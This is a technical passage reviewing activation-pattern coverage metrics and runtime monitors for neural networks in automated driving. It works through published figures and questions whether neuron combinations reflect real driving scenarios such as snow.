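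More recent measures do not use cells. Guo and colleagues observe that most layer-wise measures, including DeepCT's, reduce continuous outputs to on and off, while several newer ones use the outputs themselves. NeuraL Coverage, from 2023, calculates how much each neuron's output varies across the test set and how strongly each pair of neurons is correlated, and collects the results in a covariance matrix. Like the table at k = 2, the matrix has an entry for every pair, but it requires no threshold, so it applies to GELU as readily as to ReLU. However, it does not produce a percentage, so testers cannot aim for a full table or list the empty cells left to fill.

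## Measures built on whole-layer activation patterns

Neuron k-activation splits a layer's activation pattern into pairs or triples of neurons. Other measures use the whole pattern. Some summarise how a data set activates the layer. Others store the patterns from training so that a program can recognise an unfamiliar one while the car is driving.

### The neuron activation pattern metric

The paper that introduced neuron k-activation also contains a simpler measure, the neuron activation pattern metric. Cheng and colleagues expected images of one scenario to produce similar activation patterns, and therefore to switch on similar numbers of neurons. Their metric is the share of images that depart clearly from the most common number:

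1. The engineer collects images that all belong to one scenario, and chooses a layer with c neurons and a number of groups, γ.
2. A program counts the active neurons for each image and sorts the images into γ groups, each of which spans a range of c/γ neurons.
3. The program finds the largest group and reports the share of images outside that group and its two neighbours.

Suppose the layer has 40 neurons and the engineer chooses eight groups, so each group spans five neurons. There are 200 images of rainy, curvy tarmac roads:

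| Group | Active neurons | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5–9 | 8 |
| 3 | 10–14 | 30 |
| 4 | 15–19 | 120 |
| 5 | 20–24 | 30 |
| 7 | 30–34 | 12 |

Group 4 is the largest, and groups 3 and 5 are its neighbours. The other 20 images make the metric 20/200, or 10 percent. (In the original definition, neighbouring ranges share an end point, so an image with 15 active neurons would fit both group 3 and group 4. The table puts it in the higher one.)

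A high value means that images with the same labels activate the layer to very different degrees. Cheng and colleagues advise engineers to look for the reason. If all twelve images in group 7 showed night scenes, for example, the list of operating conditions might need an entry for day and night.

Cheng and colleagues also say that the metric reflects completeness, but it measures spread within a scenario, which can be low because the data set has little variety. Two hundred copies of one photograph would score zero, the best possible score. Adding more varied photographs of rainy bends would either leave the score at zero or raise it.

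The score also depends on the number of groups. With four groups instead of eight, the same 200 images score 6 percent, because the eight images with the fewest active neurons now fall in a group next to the largest. With two groups, the score is always zero, because every image is in the largest group or the group next to it.

Counting active neurons also ignores which neurons are active. The patterns 1100 and 0011 count as alike because each has two active neurons, even though they share none. In a layer of 40 neurons, about 138 billion different patterns have exactly 20 active neurons, and the metric treats them all the same.

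### Counting distinct patterns

One way to keep this information is to count how many different patterns a data set produces. *DeepGauge* (2018), a set of test criteria for neural networks, includes such a count, called top-k neuron patterns. An image's pattern is the list, across all layers, of the k neurons with the largest outputs in each layer, and the score is the number of distinct patterns. Only the order of the outputs matters, so the measure needs no threshold for deciding whether a neuron is on or off.

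The experiments used three small networks for handwritten digits, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, and two large ones for photographs, VGG-19 and ResNet-50:

| Network | Layers | Test images | Patterns at k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 7 | 10,000 | 76 | 915 | 3,716 |
| LeNet-4 | 8 | 10,000 | 787 | 6,190 | 9,301 |
| LeNet-5 | 9 | 10,000 | 1,136 | 6,947 | 9,684 |
| VGG-19 | 25 | 5,000 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |
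| ResNet-50 | 176 | 5,000 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

For the large networks, the number of distinct patterns is one less than the number of images, even at k = 1, so it measures little more than the size of the test set. This happens because the networks have many layers, and two images have different patterns if the most active neuron differs in any layer. But in ResNet-50, only 26.8 percent of neurons were ever the most active in their layer.

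A useful count therefore has to treat similar patterns as the same. TensorFuzz, a testing tool that Guo and colleagues describe in their survey, does this by clustering the neurons' actual outputs. It starts a new cluster when an image's outputs are more than a set distance from the existing clusters, and the coverage is the number of clusters. The result depends on the distance the tester chooses, a problem that also arises when the patterns consist of ones and zeros.

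### Recorded pattern sets

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed storing the patterns from training to check the network's decisions on the road. Their example is a scooter that the network classifies as a car. If no car in the training data produced a similar pattern, a monitor can warn the rest of the system that the training data does not support this decision.

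The monitor works as follows:

1. After training, a program runs the training images through the network again and records the activation patterns of one layer close to the output. It keeps a separate set for each class and leaves out images that the network misclassifies.
2. The program enlarges each set by adding every pattern within Hamming distance r of a recorded one.
3. In operation, the network classifies a new image, and the monitor looks up the image's pattern in the set for the predicted class. If the pattern is missing, the monitor raises a warning.

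(Cheng and colleagues write γ for the distance r, although it has nothing to do with the number of groups in the other metric.)

With three neurons and a single recorded pattern, 001, the set at r = 1 also contains 101, 011 and 000. At r = 2 it contains every pattern except 110, and at r = 3 it contains all eight, so the monitor can never raise a warning.

A warning means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within distance r. Cheng and colleagues consider this definite meaning an advantage for certification because it does not rest on a statistical estimate. The absence of a warning does not show that the training data contained a similar scene, because very different images can share a pattern.

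### Storing the patterns

An enlarged set can be far too big to list. In a layer of 40 neurons, each recorded pattern brings in 820 others at r = 2. Cheng and colleagues instead store the sets as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions, each about the state of one neuron. The answers determine whether a pattern is in the set.

The diagram saves space by merging identical parts and leaving out checks that don't affect the result. For example, 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110 are all the four-neuron patterns in which the first neuron is on and the fourth is off, so the diagram needs to include only those two neurons. A lookup checks each neuron at most once, so the time it takes does not depend on how many patterns the set contains.

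The diagrams become impractical at around 200 variables, so they can't be used to monitor every neuron in a 256-neuron layer. Cheng and colleagues therefore monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the output for a given class. They measure influence by the gradient, which is how much the output changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. For the last hidden layer, the gradient is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the output. The monitor accepts any state of the other neurons.

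The size of a diagram also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is computationally hard. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a newer alternative by Olber and colleagues that doesn't use diagrams. It stores all recorded patterns in one large array, and a graphics processor compares the new pattern with many of them at once, counting the positions that differ.

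### Results from 2018

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two image classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits from the standard MNIST data set, and they monitored all 40 neurons of its last hidden layer. The other recognised traffic signs from the German benchmark GTSRB, and they built a monitor only for stop signs, using 21 of the 84 neurons in the monitored layer.

The table shows the out-of-pattern rate on validation images, which were not in the training set, and the share of flagged images that the network misclassified.

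| r | MNIST: out-of-pattern rate | MNIST: misclassified among flagged | Stop sign: out-of-pattern rate | Stop sign: misclassified among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | – | – | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A larger r makes warnings rarer and more likely to indicate an error. On MNIST at r = 2, nearly a third of the flagged images were misclassified, compared with 1.19 percent of all images.

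The monitor also misses more errors as r grows. The MNIST percentages match a validation set of 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 119. At r = 0 the monitor flagged 766 images, including 82 of the 119 errors, or 69 percent. At r = 2 it flagged 60 images, including 19 of the errors, or 16 percent. The enlarged set contained the patterns of the other 100 misclassified images.

For the stop sign, all eight percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images. If the sample was that size, the monitor flagged 79 images at r = 0, eight of them misclassified, and 11 images at r = 3, six of them misclassified. Enlarging the set would then have removed 66 false alarms while missing only two of the errors detected at r = 0, a much better tradeoff than on MNIST. But the 54.54 percent misclassification rate among flagged images at r = 3 would be based on only 11 images, and one more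 or one fewer error would change it by nine percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing r on a validation set until unfamiliar patterns tend to coincide with misclassifications. They also tried the monitor on a network that selects the car in front for motorway driving, but published no figures for it.

### What the out-of-pattern rate shows about the data

A team can also use the same rate to check its training data. Suppose the team sets aside a random tenth of its images, builds the pattern sets from the rest, and finds that 8 percent of the images it set aside are out of pattern. About 8 percent of further images from the same source would then also produce unrecorded patterns, so the training data is missing some of the patterns that source can produce.

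A high rate can have causes other than a lack of data, such as a large number of neurons. Suppose a new image's pattern differs from the closest recorded pattern only by chance, with each neuron having a 1 percent probability of being in the other state. At r = 0, a monitor with 40 neurons would flag 33 percent of such images and a monitor with 256 neurons would flag 92 percent, although the images are equally familiar.

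Training itself is another cause, because the network has adjusted its weights to the training images and may produce more regular patterns for them than for new images of the same kind. A team can check for this with the Good–Turing estimate, which predicts how often something new will turn up. Here it is the share of training images whose pattern occurs only once in the training data. If the rate on new images at r = 0 is much higher than this share, the difference probably comes from the network rather than from gaps in the data.

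A low rate is even harder to interpret. Images chosen at random from one collection share its gaps. If the team only drove in summer, neither the training images nor the ones it set aside show snow, and the rate can be close to zero. To find such a gap, the team needs images from another source, such as a different season or city. A much higher rate on winter images than on the randomly chosen ones, with the same neurons and the same r, would suggest that the training data lacks something. Even then, as Cheng and colleagues note in their tutorial, the cause could be either insufficient data collection or an input outside what the network was meant to handle.

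This check does have one practical advantage over neuron k-activation, which is that an engineer can look at and label an out-of-pattern image but not an empty cell.

Enlarging the set lowers the rate even when no images are added. On MNIST, the rate fell from 7.66 to 0.6 percent with the same network and training data, because each recorded pattern accounted for 821 patterns instead of one. A team could reach almost any target this way. A rate is therefore meaningful only together with r and the number of monitored neurons, and two data sets are comparable only if both values are the same.

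Choosing r to suit the warnings is reasonable for a monitor, but it makes the rate a poor measure of completeness. In the safety argument outlined in *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng and colleagues separate the two purposes, using coverage of labelled scenarios as evidence that the data is complete and pattern monitoring as protection during operation.

### Enlarging the set by possible changes to the input

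Hamming distance gives every neuron equal weight. At r = 1, the set includes patterns with any one neuron switched, whether its sum was just below zero or far from it. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) instead adds the patterns that a small change to the input could cause. For each training image, the method calculates the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron could take if the input, or the output of an earlier layer, changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. If this range crosses the threshold, the monitor accepts both states for that neuron; otherwise it accepts only the original state.

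The small network by Sun and colleagues shows the difference. Its first hidden layer computes the sums 4a + b, −2b and −a + b, and the input (0.1, 0) produces the pattern 100. If a and b can each change by up to 0.04, the sums have these ranges:

| Neuron | Sum | Range | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | on |
| 2 | 0 | −0.08 to 0.08 | on or off |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.18 to −0.02 | off |

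The robust monitor stores 100 and 110. Hamming enlargement with r = 1 would also add 000 and 101, which no change of this size can produce. For the input (0.1, 0.5), none of the three neurons can switch, so the robust monitor stores only the original pattern, 101.

This construction guarantees that an input within Δ of a training image never triggers a warning. However, the calculated ranges are worst-case estimates, so in a deep network the set may include patterns that could not occur.

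Cheng developed the method after using pattern monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network planned a vehicle's path from camera images. Small changes in daylight caused false alarms, and enlarging the sets with validation data did not solve the problem. The best standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62 percent of images. The robust version reduced this to 0.125 percent while detecting about the same share of unfamiliar situations, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track. Cheng gives no figures for those detections. Some monitors with no false alarms, Cheng reports, hardly ever raised a warning.

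Even the lower rate could be a nuisance in a car. At ten images per second, a rate of 0.62 percent means one false alarm every 16 seconds on average, and 0.125 percent means one every 80 seconds.

### Monitoring ranges of values

An on-off pattern stays the same even if an active neuron's output is a hundred times larger than it ever was in training. Interval monitors, also called box monitors, can detect such outputs. They record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs over the training data, usually widen that range by a small margin, and raise a warning if any neuron leaves its range.

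A box has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't record which values occur together. Suppose two neurons output (0.1, 0.9) for some training images and (0.9, 0.1) for the others. Each neuron's range is 0.1 to 0.9, so the box accepts (0.9, 0.9), although the two neurons were never high together. An on-off monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have recorded only the patterns 01 and 10, so it would flag (0.9, 0.9), whose pattern is 11.

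Cheng's 2020 paper combines both ideas by giving each neuron two bits, which divide its values into four intervals coded 00, 01, 10 and 11. A diagram limited to 200 variables can then hold only about 100 neurons. Hamming distance also no longer measures similarity well, according to the 2023 tutorial. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which have another interval between them, differ in only one.

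Another remedy is to sort the training images into clusters and draw a separate box around each. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, use activation patterns to form the clusters. In fully connected ReLU networks, they cluster the images of each class by the Hamming distance between their patterns, then record the range of every monitored value within each cluster. In convolutional networks, they replace each filter's on-off state with the fraction of positions at which it is active. The boxes also include each filter's smallest and largest value, so that averaging does not hide a strong response to a small, distant object.

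Yahiaoui and colleagues' method gives each image a score instead of a yes or no. The score is the number of activation values that fall outside a cluster's ranges, using the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class. An image whose values all fall within that cluster's ranges scores zero. They report that the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images well, but they tested it on image classification rather than driving.

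Detecting unfamiliar images may not require combinations of neurons. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) measure how well the training data covers the states of individual neurons, accounting for each neuron's influence on the network's decision. They report better detection than 21 earlier methods on three standard image benchmarks.

### Recent results on driving perception

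Recent work on driving has moved from stored patterns to trained monitors, which predict whether the object detector is making a mistake. A stored pattern set shows whether an input is unfamiliar, but the detector can also make mistakes on familiar inputs, such as an ordinary street.

In 2023, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from a camera-based detector's activations, when the detector's precision on an image would fall below a set level (*Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*). They evaluated this monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with an error than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

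Simplifying the activations first improved some results. On the Berkeley Deep Drive data set, setting the smallest 75 percent of values to zero raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81 and reduced the share of missed errors from 24 to 11 percent. On KITTI, a smaller driving data set, the version with the highest AUROC raised it from 0.81 to 0.84 but missed 49 percent of errors instead of 37.

One of Yatbaz and colleagues' variants came close to an on-off pattern, because it also set all the remaining values in an image to the same number. The monitor trained on these patterns put most images in a single category, and they left it out of their comparison. This was one experiment with one kind of monitor, but it suggests that the size of the activations, which on-off patterns discard, can matter for predicting detection errors.

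In the most recent driving result, from October 2026, *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored a detector that finds road users in LiDAR data, the three-dimensional measurements of a laser scanner. The monitor had to recognise frames in which the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead of the car. It summarised the activations of each channel (the output of one filter) with five statistics, including the mean and the maximum, and processed four successive frames together.

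The best version reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using a single frame. Yatbaz and colleagues also tried a method closer to a recorded pattern set, which measured the distance from a new frame's statistics to those of the 50 most similar error-free training frames. This method reached an AUROC of 0.617.

To catch 95 percent of the frames with a missed road user, the monitor also flagged 75.9 percent of the frames without one. The test set had 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, so the monitor would raise about 4,740 warnings, of which about 870, or 18 percent, would be correct. Random warnings would be correct only slightly less often, at 15 percent. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor can supplement other evidence but cannot serve as a safety mechanism by itself.

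They also compared three layers and found the earlier ones more informative about missed objects in LiDAR data. Combining two early and middle layers gave the best result, while the latest layer was the weakest on its own, with an AUROC of 0.637. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen layers close to the output for both neuron k-activation and the pattern sets, because they expected high-level features there.

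## Whether neuron combinations correspond to driving scenarios

Neuron k-activation can reveal missing driving situations only if combinations of neurons correspond to situations. Cheng and colleagues argue in a few lines that they do:

1. A ReLU neuron in a late layer is on when the network has detected a high-level feature, say a vehicle or a bend.
2. A combination of neurons that are on and off therefore describes a kind of scene.
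3. An empty cell in the table therefore means that the data lacks that kind of scene.

The paper treats this as an assumption and reports no experiment that tests it.

### The case for the inference

The metric's main attraction is that it needs no labels. Cheng and colleagues point out that combinations of neurons form scenarios that are independent of the listed operating conditions. Suppose no expert listed a low sun behind the car in front, but the network has one neuron for glare and another for vehicles. If no image contained both glare and a vehicle, the cell with both neurons on would be empty. Engineers would then have found a gap they could not have found from their list, although they would still have to work out what the cell represented.

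In 2017, Pei and colleagues cited apparent evidence that each neuron tends to extract a specific feature independently of the others. They gave this as an intuitive reason why neuron coverage is a good measure of how comprehensive a test is.

Similar reasoning has had some success with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Guo and colleagues describe two measures that divide the range of each number into sections and count the combinations of sections that the test images reach. The measures are based on the assumption that the numbers encode high-level features.

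In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) tested their own version on small computer-generated pictures of a single shape. The pictures vary in five known properties: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. With pictures in two sizes, median coverage of three-way combinations was 60.6 percent. Adding about 12,000 pictures in a third size raised it to 70.9 percent, while adding about 221,000 in the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2 percent. In 585 of 750 comparisons across all five properties, adding pictures with new values raised coverage more than adding a much larger number with existing values.

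A learned representation can reflect variety without labels, at least in simple pictures. But an autoencoder has to retain whatever it needs to redraw the picture, and a driving network does not. Dola and colleagues give the example of networks trained on the same images from a forward-facing car camera to predict collisions, steer within a lane or detect pedestrians. These networks would learn different representations because each task depends on different features.

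### The authors' earlier doubt

Three of the researchers who proposed neuron k-activation had published an objection to this kind of measure a month earlier, in May 2018. Cheng and colleagues considered criteria based on a network's internal structure less likely to provide direct benefits, because nobody can enforce what a neuron means. Engineers can only study its meaning afterwards, for example with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output.

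The June paper does not answer this objection. It makes a related criticism of neuron coverage, that a single neuron's activation is usually not strongly connected to the network's result. Neuron k-activation uses pairs and triples of neurons instead, but engineers who don't know what the individual neurons mean don't know what the combinations mean either.

Engineers could give a neuron a fixed meaning, for example by training it to activate for snow. But they would need images labelled for snow, and needing labels would remove the metric's main advantage over a table of operating conditions.

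### Neurons with several meanings

Later research on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, has added to the doubt. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives examples from networks that process both images and text. One neuron responds strongly to both donuts and carrots, and another to people in some images and a bracket in others. Some neurons are more specific, such as one that responds to airplanes and airports.

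Polysemantic neurons are common in image classifiers too. According to *QPM* (2025), they occur in all deep learning models not specifically designed to prevent them. The paper suggests this is likely because an additional, unrelated response does little harm on many training images.

Choosing a late layer may make the problem worse. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared two stages of an image network and found significantly more polysemanticity in the later one. The median score in the later stage was higher than three quarters of the scores in the earlier stage. The top-scoring neurons in the later stage responded to more complex things, such as dog faces and car wheels, while those in the earlier stage responded to textures and simple patterns. This result fits Cheng and colleagues' expectation that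 late layers contain high-level features, but not their assumption that each neuron detects one feature.

A polysemantic neuron can hide a gap in scenario coverage. Suppose one neuron is on for both cyclists and wet tarmac, and another is on for lorries. A photograph of a lorry on a wet road fills the table cell for both neurons being on, even if the data contains no image of a cyclist next to a lorry.

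A feature can also be spread over many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that researchers have increasingly turned from individual neurons to other units, such as directions. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons' outputs. It can separate two scenes even if no neuron switches on or off, as in this invented example:

| Road | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 | Activation pattern | Neuron 2 minus neuron 1 |
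|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 2.0 | 1.5 | 11 | −0.5 |
| snow | 1.6 | 1.9 | 11 | 0.3 |

The snow and dry-road scenes fill the same cell in this layer's table, but a ReLU neuron in the next layer that subtracts the first output from the second would be on for snow and off for a dry road.

### A full table without snow

Even if every neuron detected exactly one feature, the metric could miss a whole class of scenes. Take a layer with two neurons. The first is on when there is a vehicle ahead and the second when the road curves, and neither distinguishes a dry road from snow. The data consists of four photographs, all taken on dry roads:

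| Photograph | Activation pattern |
|---|---|
| no vehicle, straight road | 00 |
| vehicle ahead, straight road | 10 |
| no vehicle, curve | 01 |
| vehicle ahead, curve | 11 |

The photographs fill all four pair cells, so neuron k-activation is 100 percent at k = 2 even though the data contains no snow. Increasing k would not reveal this omission, because the data already contains every activation pattern that the layer can produce.

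A table of operating conditions would show the gap if it included road surface. With two values each for vehicle, road shape and surface, the table has 12 cells, one for each pair of values from different conditions. The four photographs fill eight cells (67 percent), and the four empty cells all involve snow. Two more photographs would fill those cells, one of a vehicle on a straight snowy road and one of a snowy curve without a vehicle. Adding them would not change the neuron score, which is already 100 percent.

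A network that doesn't distinguish snow from a dry road needs training images of snow more than one that already does. A car needs more distance to brake on snow, so a network that chooses the same speed for both surfaces is driving either too fast on snow or needlessly slowly on dry roads. Leaving snow out of the data would be reasonable if the correct output were the same on both.

Blind spots like this are most likely where the training data has gaps. A network learns its features from that data, so if the data contains no snow, training does not favour a neuron that separates snow from tarmac. Engineers who use the network's activations to look for gaps in the data may therefore miss the lack of snow. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, some might still change state on snow by accident, and a snowy photograph could fill new cells, but the engineers would need such a photograph to find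 out.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, similarly described neuron coverage as specific to the implementation and unable to reflect the completeness of the identified scenes. It suggested coverage based on the operational design domain as a topic for future research.

### Why retraining changes the score

The score depends on the trained network as well as the data set. Suppose a team retrains the network from the snow example, and the second neuron now responds to vehicles as well as curves. The photograph of a vehicle on a straight road then produces the pattern 11 instead of 10. The same four photographs now fill only three of the four cells, so the score falls from 100 to 75 percent. No photograph could fill the empty cell, because every vehicle now switches on both neurons.

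Such changes are plausible because training does not tie a particular meaning to a particular neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that the initial weights, which are usually random, can make neurons polysemantic even when a network has enough capacity to keep features separate. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025), a paper on merging adapted versions of a model, makes the related point that weight changes at the same position in two versions do not necessarily have the same meaning or function.

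This limits how a team can use the score over time. As long as the network stays the same, adding images can only raise neuron k-activation or leave it unchanged. If the team adds images and then retrains the network, the score can fall. A list of empty cells from the old network is also of little use with the new one, since neurons 17 and 40 may now respond to other things.

The team could keep one old network only for measuring data, which would make scores comparable from month to month. But the scores would then describe how the data activates neurons in the old network, not the one in the car. A table of operating conditions avoids this problem because its labels don't depend on which network the team trains.

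### DeepTest's measurements

Tian and colleagues made the most detailed measurements on driving networks. They tested three entries from a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. The networks, Chauffeur, Rambo and Epoch, calculate a steering angle from camera images. The researchers measured neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.2, which counts neurons individually, not in pairs.

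Tian and colleagues first compared the share of neurons each image activated with the steering angle the network produced. The rank correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch, all statistically significant. They concluded that neuron coverage can approximate the diversity of inputs and outputs well.

The figures for Chauffeur and Rambo hardly support this. A correlation of −0.10 accounts for about one percent of the variation in rank, and it is significant only because there were so many images. The difference between left and right turns was also negligible in both networks as a whole. Epoch's correlation of 0.78 is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison of left and right turns. If left turns count as positive, as in the paper's table, the correlation implies that they activate more neurons, but the direct comparison found slightly more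 for right turns.

Even a strong correlation between a measure and steering would be weak evidence that the measure distinguishes scenarios. A straight road requires the same steering angle in sunshine, rain or snow, so a measure could follow the angle perfectly without distinguishing these conditions. The share of active neurons also doesn't show which neurons were active.

In a second set of experiments, Tian and colleagues altered existing images in seven ways: blurring, rotating, scaling, shearing, shifting, and changing the brightness or contrast. Different alterations activated different neurons in every network except the recurrent part of Chauffeur. They also measured how far altered versions of 100 images could raise neuron coverage. They first made 7,000 versions with fixed settings, then ran a search that kept combinations of alterations that activated new neurons. The search produced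 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo, which consists of three subnetworks.

| Network | 100 original images | 7,000 altered images | Images from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first subnetwork | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second subnetwork | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third subnetwork | 97% | 97% | 98% |

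In the second Rambo subnetwork, coverage more than doubled, although every image still showed one of the original 100 scenes. A brighter image might represent a different time of day. Shearing at most imitates a different camera angle, but it increased the number of active neurons in Epoch by a median of 398 percent, more than any other single alteration. DeepTest can also add rain and fog, which do correspond to operating conditions, but Tian and colleagues did not include them in these coverage measurements.

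Their test for errors also treats most of these images as equivalent for driving, since it is based on the assumption that the correct steering angle stays nearly the same after a change in lighting or weather, or after a small shift or rotation. By that standard, an image can activate many new neurons without giving the car a new steering task.

The column for the original images also shows that the score depends heavily on the network. The 100 images appear to be the same for both networks, yet they activated 25 percent of the neurons in Epoch and 97 percent in one part of Rambo. These networks differ in design as well as training, so retraining a single network would probably change its score by less.

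### Comparisons with labelled scenes

No study appears to have scored driving data sets with neuron k-activation and compared the scores with the variety of their labelled scenes. Such a comparison would provide the most direct evidence of whether neuron combinations correspond to driving scenarios.

The closest work on driving is *SCOUT* (2025), a small model that estimates scenario coverage from features already computed by a car's navigation software. It clearly outperformed simpler models in experiments on 90,000 real driving scenes, so internal features can carry information about scenarios. But *SCOUT* needed labels to learn how to interpret those features, and the labels came from a large vision-language model trained on human annotations. *SCOUT* does not show that counting on-off combinations of neurons, without labels, would reveal the same information.

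Outside driving, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, compared coverage measures on image sets they considered more or less diverse. One set contained 10,000 real test images. Another contained 10,000 images made by adding random noise to copies of just 100 of them. They argued that a good measure should give the real images a higher score.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute this ranking in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argue that diversity depends on whether one compares pixels, meaning or neuron outputs. Two images that look almost the same to a person can produce very different neuron outputs, and images that look very different can produce similar ones, so the noisy copies may count as varied when compared by neuron outputs.

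This criticism of the experiment is fair, but it counts against using neurons to measure scenario coverage. If the 100 originals were photographs of roads, the noisy copies would show at most 100 scenes, however much the neuron outputs varied. A driving team needs a measure that barely increases when those copies are added.

Autoencoder-based measures may reflect driving scenarios better than neuron combinations do. In the thesis *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola reports that the autoencoder measure responds more to feature diversity than the existing coverage measures it was compared with. Dola helped develop the method, so independent confirmation would be useful.

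### A check that a team could run

A team doesn't have to wait for such a study, because it can test its own network and data. It needs a sample of images with labels for the operating conditions, which many teams already have. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), coverage arguments in driving mostly consider one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three. The check compares these labels with the neuron table:

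1. For every filled neuron cell, a program counts the images with each value of each operating condition.
2. The team compares these shares with those in the whole sample.
3. The program removes all images with one value, such as snow, and recalculates the score.
4. For comparison, it removes the same number of randomly chosen images without snow and recalculates the score again.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 labelled images show snow. If a neuron cell contains 250 images and 25 of them are snowy, its share of snowy images is 10 percent, the same as in the whole sample, so knowing that an image is in that cell doesn't help predict whether it shows snow. If 48 of the 60 images in another cell are snowy, the share is 80 percent, and that combination of neurons seems to be connected with snow.

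The removal test shows whether the score would have revealed the gap. Suppose the layer has 256 neurons and the 1,000 images fill 90,000 of its 130,560 pair cells, or 68.9 percent. Removing the snowy images leaves 89,950 cells full, while removing 100 other images at random leaves an average of 89,960. The score rounds to 68.9 percent in all three cases, so a team that had never collected snowy images would have seen practically the same score.

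About 900 of the 90,000 filled cells would pass a statistical test at the one percent level by chance alone, so the team should confirm any connection on a second set of labelled images. Conditions that occur together can also produce misleading connections. If most of the snowy photographs show empty roads, a cell for "no vehicle" will contain many snowy images even though neither neuron responds to snow. Comparing only images with the same amount of traffic would remove this effect.

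Usman and colleagues advise testers to record the number of images in each cell. That number is useful here too, because all the filled cells connected with snow could come from a single photograph.

This check works only for labelled conditions, while the metric's main appeal is that it might also cover scenes nobody listed. To test whether it does, engineers could look at the images in cells that have no clear connection with any label. If the images in one cell all showed glare from a wet road, for example, that cell would correspond to a condition missing from the list, and the team could add it. If the images had nothing recognisable in common, the team could not learn which scenes it had covered by filling that cell.

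## Which neuron combinations can occur at all

An empty cell can also mean that no input can make the network produce that combination. The denominator of neuron k-activation, (c choose k) × 2ᵏ, includes such cells because it counts every on-off combination of every group of k neurons. A data set that contains every combination the network can produce can therefore score well below 100 percent.

### A layer that cannot score 100 percent

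Take a layer of three neurons that receives a single number x and computes ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1). Neuron 1 is on when x is above 0, neuron 2 when x is above 1, and neuron 3 when x is below −1. As x increases, the layer goes through four patterns:

| Value of x | Activation pattern |
|---|---|
| below −1 | 001 |
| from −1 to 0 | 000 |
| above 0, up to 1 | 100 |
| above 1 | 110 |

The other four of the eight patterns never occur. Neuron 2 cannot be on while neuron 1 is off, since any number above 1 is also above 0. Neuron 3 cannot be on together with either of the others, since no number is both below −1 and above 0. This rules out one cell for each pair:

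| Pair of neurons | Combinations that occur | Impossible combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 00, 10, 11 | 01 |
| 1 and 3 | 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
| 2 and 3 | 00, 01, 10 | 11 |

Even a data set with every possible value of x fills only 9 of the 12 pair cells and scores 75 percent. The remedy is to divide by the number of reachable cells, meaning those that at least one permitted input can fill. The full data set then scores 9/9 (100 percent). A data set with only x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 fills five cells, so its score rises from 5/12 (42 percent) to 5/9 (56 percent).

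Cheng and colleagues introduced neuron k-activation without a correction for neuron combinations that cannot occur. Such a correction would be harder than the one for labelled conditions, because the impossible combinations depend on the network's weights instead of an expert's rules and can change whenever a team retrains the network.

Deeper layers have impossible combinations too. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer outputs ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). In the second layer, neuron 1 subtracts the other two outputs from ReLU(y), while neurons 2 and 3 copy ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Together, the six neurons can produce only 7 of the 64 conceivable patterns.

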